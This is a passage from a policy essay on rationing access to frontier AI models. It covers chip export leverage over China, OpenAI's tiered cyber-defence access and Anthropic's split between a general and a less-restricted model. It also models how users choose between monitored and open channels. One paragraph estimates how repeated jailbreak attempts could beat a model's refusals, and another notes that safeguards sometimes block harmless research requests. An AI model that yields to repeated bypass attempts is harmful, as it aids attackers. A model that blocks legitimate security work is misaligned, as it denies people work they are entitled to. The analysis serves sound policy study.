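A coalition without China could slow Chinese developers for some time, but much less effectively if China could make enough good chips itself. China can't do that yet. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has begun making a type of memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

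That gives the United States a limited period in which it can bargain with chips. It could offer China more of them in return for inspections and a shared cap, much as the Diffusion Rule offered larger quotas to countries that signed security agreements. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic instead argues for using this period to tighten controls so that democracies can build a commanding lead. The Chinese experts Qi quotes already see American talk of slowing down as an attempt to contain China, and they want the major economies to coordinate instead. Each new restriction gives China a stronger reason to build its own chips, and once China has them, the United States has less to offer.

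## Does rationing access to finished models steer their use?

A company that can't get the chips to train a frontier model may still be able to rent one by the token. Developers decide who gets access, and in 2026 they began restricting the most dangerous functions of their best models to approved users. These restrictions determine who can use a model's functions, unlike a deployment licence, which would determine whether the developer may release the model at all. They affect people who depend on that developer's model much more than people who can download a different one.

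### How OpenAI rations Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then released the model first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

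OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Other defenders would get access once OpenAI was confident that the model was helping them without helping attackers too much. OpenAI gave no date and published no test for deciding this.

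OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for finding flaws and proving that an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, restricts what they may do, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key.

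The Blue and Red tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. On OpenAI's own test of advanced cyber requests, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent, the Blue version 2 per cent and the specialised Red model 95 per cent. Blue removes filters that block routine defensive work but adds almost nothing for the hardest requests, so the most important decision is who gets access to Red.

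The public version still needs safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be lower, because OpenAI also has filters outside the model and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, but how much lower depends on whether OpenAI notices the earlier attempts.

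Anyone who accepts those limits can buy Astra at OpenAI's list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Access to the restricted functions doesn't depend on ability to pay, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

The programme grew during the autumn. On 5 November OpenAI gave a limited number of Red customers a new model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that thousands of security professionals now take part in Daybreak. Users of OpenAI's cyber models include NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber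 defenses with AI*. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic sells one model as two products. Claude Fable 5, launched in June, was for general use and passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government.

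Anthropic said Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, though they sometimes caught harmless requests. That average doesn't show how the interruptions are distributed among users. If 2 per cent of customers are security or biology researchers and the safeguards interrupt every one of their sessions, the overall rate could still be well below 5 per cent.

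The September versions kept the same split. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use it. Fable 5.1 costs the same per token as Astra, according to Laurent's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models.

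The US government has no general power to approve users, but it influences both companies' choices. It tests the models, uses the restricted versions itself, and in June used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. President Trump's June order also lets developers voluntarily give the government a preview of powerful models before any other trusted partner sees them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. It warns that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of public political debate with little notice.

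The newsletter writer okhodjaev distinguishes these negotiations from companies' policies on which countries they serve. Those policies are commercial terms, written with sanctions and export law in mind. A hospital in a country that neither developer serves may not know whether a government or a company has shut it out, or whom to ask to reconsider.

### What a public scheme would add

No government runs a public scheme for allocating access to restricted models. Suppose one required the developer of a model like Astra to offer 1,000 places in its most capable cyber tier, with 500 reserved for organisations that run essential services, 200 for independent researchers, 200 for defenders in smaller countries and 100 for applicants who win an appeal. The first 200 users would start immediately, the next 300 after two months and the rest after four, unless an independent review found serious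 misuse.

The government publishes the entry conditions. Applicants the developer turns down get written reasons and a decision from an outside panel within two weeks. Compared with Daybreak, this would give applicants a date to plan for and some protection from favouritism. A water company could also learn which security measure it lacked and apply again.

Publishing the conditions also helps attackers, who could set up a front company that meets them. The government could keep some fraud checks secret, as banks do, but an applicant that failed one would find it hard to appeal. Expanding access in stages helps because misuse becomes more likely as more organisations gain access. If each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing somebody who will misuse the model, the chance of at least one such person is 18 per cent among 200 organisations and 99 per cent among 5,000, and at that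 size the scheme would depend on monitoring rather than vetting.

Without reserved places, ordinary commercial priorities would leave out some useful applicants. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricted access concentrates control in a few companies and reduces competition. Independent researchers can check some of that power, but they need different kinds of access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends common names for these: "black-box" for a tester who can only use the model, "white-box" for one who can examine its internal workings, and "grey-box" for anything in between.

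A government would have little evidence on which to base its conditions. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, argue that how different kinds of access change a model's benefits and risks is poorly understood. Each scheduled expansion of access could supply some of that evidence if the developer had to publish how many flaws users found, how many were fixed and how much misuse it detected.

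### Why the highest bidder is often the wrong user

Auctions suit ordinary access quite well. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, points out that every extra user of a frontier model takes up a lot of compute, unlike an extra user of ordinary software. When compute is short, someone has to wait. If a drug company would pay $50,000 for a night of computing and an advertising agency would pay $10,000, it makes sense to sell the night to the drug company, and the agency can run its job later.

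When access to dangerous functions is auctioned, attackers bid too high and defenders bid too low. An attacker's bid, like a developer's bid for a training licence, leaves out the harm to other people. A defender who fixes a flaw in free software protects everybody who uses it but earns little or nothing. Suppose a flaw could earn a criminal gang $5 million and cost its victims $50 million. If the volunteers who maintain the software have only $10,000 to spend on finding it first, the gang will outbid them in any auction it can enter.

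The cost of using the model won't keep attackers away either. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a hunt that covered 948 potential flaws in Linux, or about $1,300 each. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through OpenAI. That many tokens would cost at most $15 million at Astra's list prices, which a hostile government could easily afford.

A government could vet users first and then auction capacity among those who pass. If the vetting works, this excludes the gang, but a bank can still outbid the volunteers. Fees also favor richer users, though to a lesser degree. It makes more sense to charge banks and large software companies enough to cover the cost of their use, and to give volunteers and small hospitals free access.

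### RAND's two channels

Excluding attackers from an approved channel doesn't stop them from using another one. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between channels that society can monitor, such as a developer's online service, and channels it can't. In the model, users compare the costs of each, and policies such as licences and hardware controls work by changing those costs. RAND asks when such a change steers users towards monitored channels, when it achieves little, and when it backfires by pushing them into unmonitored ones.

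The formula and numbers that follow illustrate the same choice but are not RAND's. Let v be what a user would gain in a year from a frontier model. Using it through the monitored channel costs c, which covers the price and also the trouble caused by identity checks, delays and wrongful refusals. An open-weight model gives the user only a fraction q of the same gain, and costs s to run. The user gains v − c from the monitored channel and qv − s from the open model, so it prefers the monitored channel as long as

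c < (1 − q) × v + s

The right-hand side is the most that a user will tolerate before leaving. This limit falls as open models improve. A user that would lose from using either channel uses neither.

Suppose there are 600 hospitals, 300 security researchers and 100 criminals, and an open model is 70 per cent as useful as the frontier one.

- Each hospital would gain $40,000 from the frontier model and would have to spend $30,000 to run an open one, because it has few technical staff.
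- Each researcher would gain $100,000 and can run an open model for $10,000.
- Each criminal has the same gain and cost as a researcher but can't pass the identity checks.

| Policy | Hospitals | Researchers | Criminals | Users in the uncontrolled channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored channel costs $20,000 | Monitored | Monitored | Uncontrolled | 100 |
| Its cost rises to $30,000 | Monitored | Monitored | Uncontrolled | 100 |
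| Its cost rises to $45,000 | None | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | 400 |
| It stays at $45,000, and the open model costs $10,000 more | None | Monitored | Uncontrolled | 100 |
| It returns to $20,000, and the open model costs $65,000 more | Monitored | Monitored | None | 0 |

Raising the cost of the monitored channel to $30,000 does little because nobody is close to switching. At $45,000, researchers leave the channel because they will accept a cost of at most $40,000, and the hospitals lose access altogether. The criminals never used the monitored channel, so making it stricter doesn't affect them.

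Raising the cost of the open model steers users as intended. An extra $10,000 is enough to bring the researchers back, because they were close to switching. The criminals gain $60,000 from the open model before any increase, so stopping them takes an increase of more than $60,000.

That last policy would be hard to carry out. A government could require cloud companies to check who rents chips to run powerful open models, but it couldn't do much about a gang that owned a few dozen chips. The policy would also raise costs for universities, and for companies that run open models to keep their data private. The example leaves out these users, and including them would make the policy look worse.

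Having 400 users in the uncontrolled channel is also not necessarily four times as dangerous as having 100, because the additional 300 are researchers, and genuine researchers are harmless there. But nobody will notice if one of them is an impostor, and 300 capable researchers may build better open-model tools that criminals can also use.

Some evidence suggests that defenders are feeling this pressure. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. That doesn't show that researchers are leaving. To find out, a government would need to know what applicants do after they are refused access. Developers could partly learn this by surveying them.

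*Sovereignty by Download*, a newsletter piece from the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes a similar argument about countries. It compares open AI models with cryptocurrency, which spread in places that Western finance had excluded or priced out. The comparison is loose, since a cryptocurrency becomes more useful as more people accept it, while an open model works just as well for a single user. But countries that expect to lose access to American models have a reason to invest in alternatives beforehand. Reserved places would weaken that reason only if those countries trusted the United States not to cancel the reservations.

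### When open models catch up

The switching point moves even if the government changes nothing. If the open model in the example improves from 70 to 90 per cent as useful, the highest cost researchers will accept for a monitored channel falls from $40,000 to $20,000. All 300 researchers would then leave a $30,000 channel that they would previously have stayed with.

How soon that happens depends on how far behind open models are. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind is a rough guide. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls, discusses the possibility that open models will roughly catch up within a few quarters. Both sources are about general ability, and the gap may be different for cyberattacks. An open model that matched Astra overall could still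 be well behind GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for that work.

Developers can help maintain the gap themselves. When a request looks like an attempt at distillation, Fable 5 sometimes passes it to the weaker model, so a rival learns less from the answer. If Chinese developers do close about half of the American lead through distillation, this could lengthen the period in which restricting access has an effect.

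Truth on the Market argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models, because a company that provides access is often best placed to detect and stop abuse. That is a good reason to keep monitored access cheap and pleasant to use, but monitoring offers little protection against a skilled attacker who knows the company is watching.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that restrictions may have a place but thinks stopping the spread of dangerous models is the wrong aim for any period much longer than two years. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a separate RAND model, reaches a compatible result. Once a developer has shown that something is possible, the cost of copying it tends to fall, so more people find it worth paying. Policies that raise the cost affect those who were barely willing to pay it, and delay copying for a limited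 time.

The calculation is much like the one for a compute tax. If a policy multiplies the cost of a capability by m, and that cost falls by a factor of g every year, the policy delays each buyer by ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years. Doubling the cost delays buyers by about seven and a half months if costs fall threefold a year, and by about three and a half months if they fall tenfold. As costs fall, a government has to watch more people, so Sytsma recommends enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as that number rises.

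### Using the head start

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank has to repair every flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Early access gives the bank time to make repairs before an attack can begin.

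Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software has 100 flaws. The bank fixes a tenth of the remaining flaws each week, and the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one that is left.

| Head start | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% |
| 12 weeks | 28 | 76% |
| 26 weeks | 6 or 7 | 28% |

The first 12 weeks of access are enough to fix most of the flaws, but this reduces the risk of a break-in by only a quarter. The later weeks reduce it more, because a break-in becomes unlikely only when very few flaws remain. If open models trail by about six months and a bank waits the first 14 weeks for approval, it has 12 weeks left and its risk is 76 per cent instead of 28. A public scheme with careful criteria, interviews and appeals could easily take that long. Approving defenders before the model is ready would avoid most of the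 delay.

The bank also needs a reason to repair its software quickly. Making it pay for the harm a break-in does to its customers would provide one, but in the model, making it pay in full can be a mistake even when it has a head start. An attacker who expects quick repairs will search faster too, and the bank's extra spending can then cost more than it saves.

Sytsma suggests using the head start to control whatever an attacker needs besides the model, since those things may stay scarce after the model has spread. Someone who wants to make a pathogen, for example, still needs biological materials and laboratory equipment, and suppliers can check who is buying them. Most cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, so the value of the head start against them depends mostly on what defenders repair before it ends.
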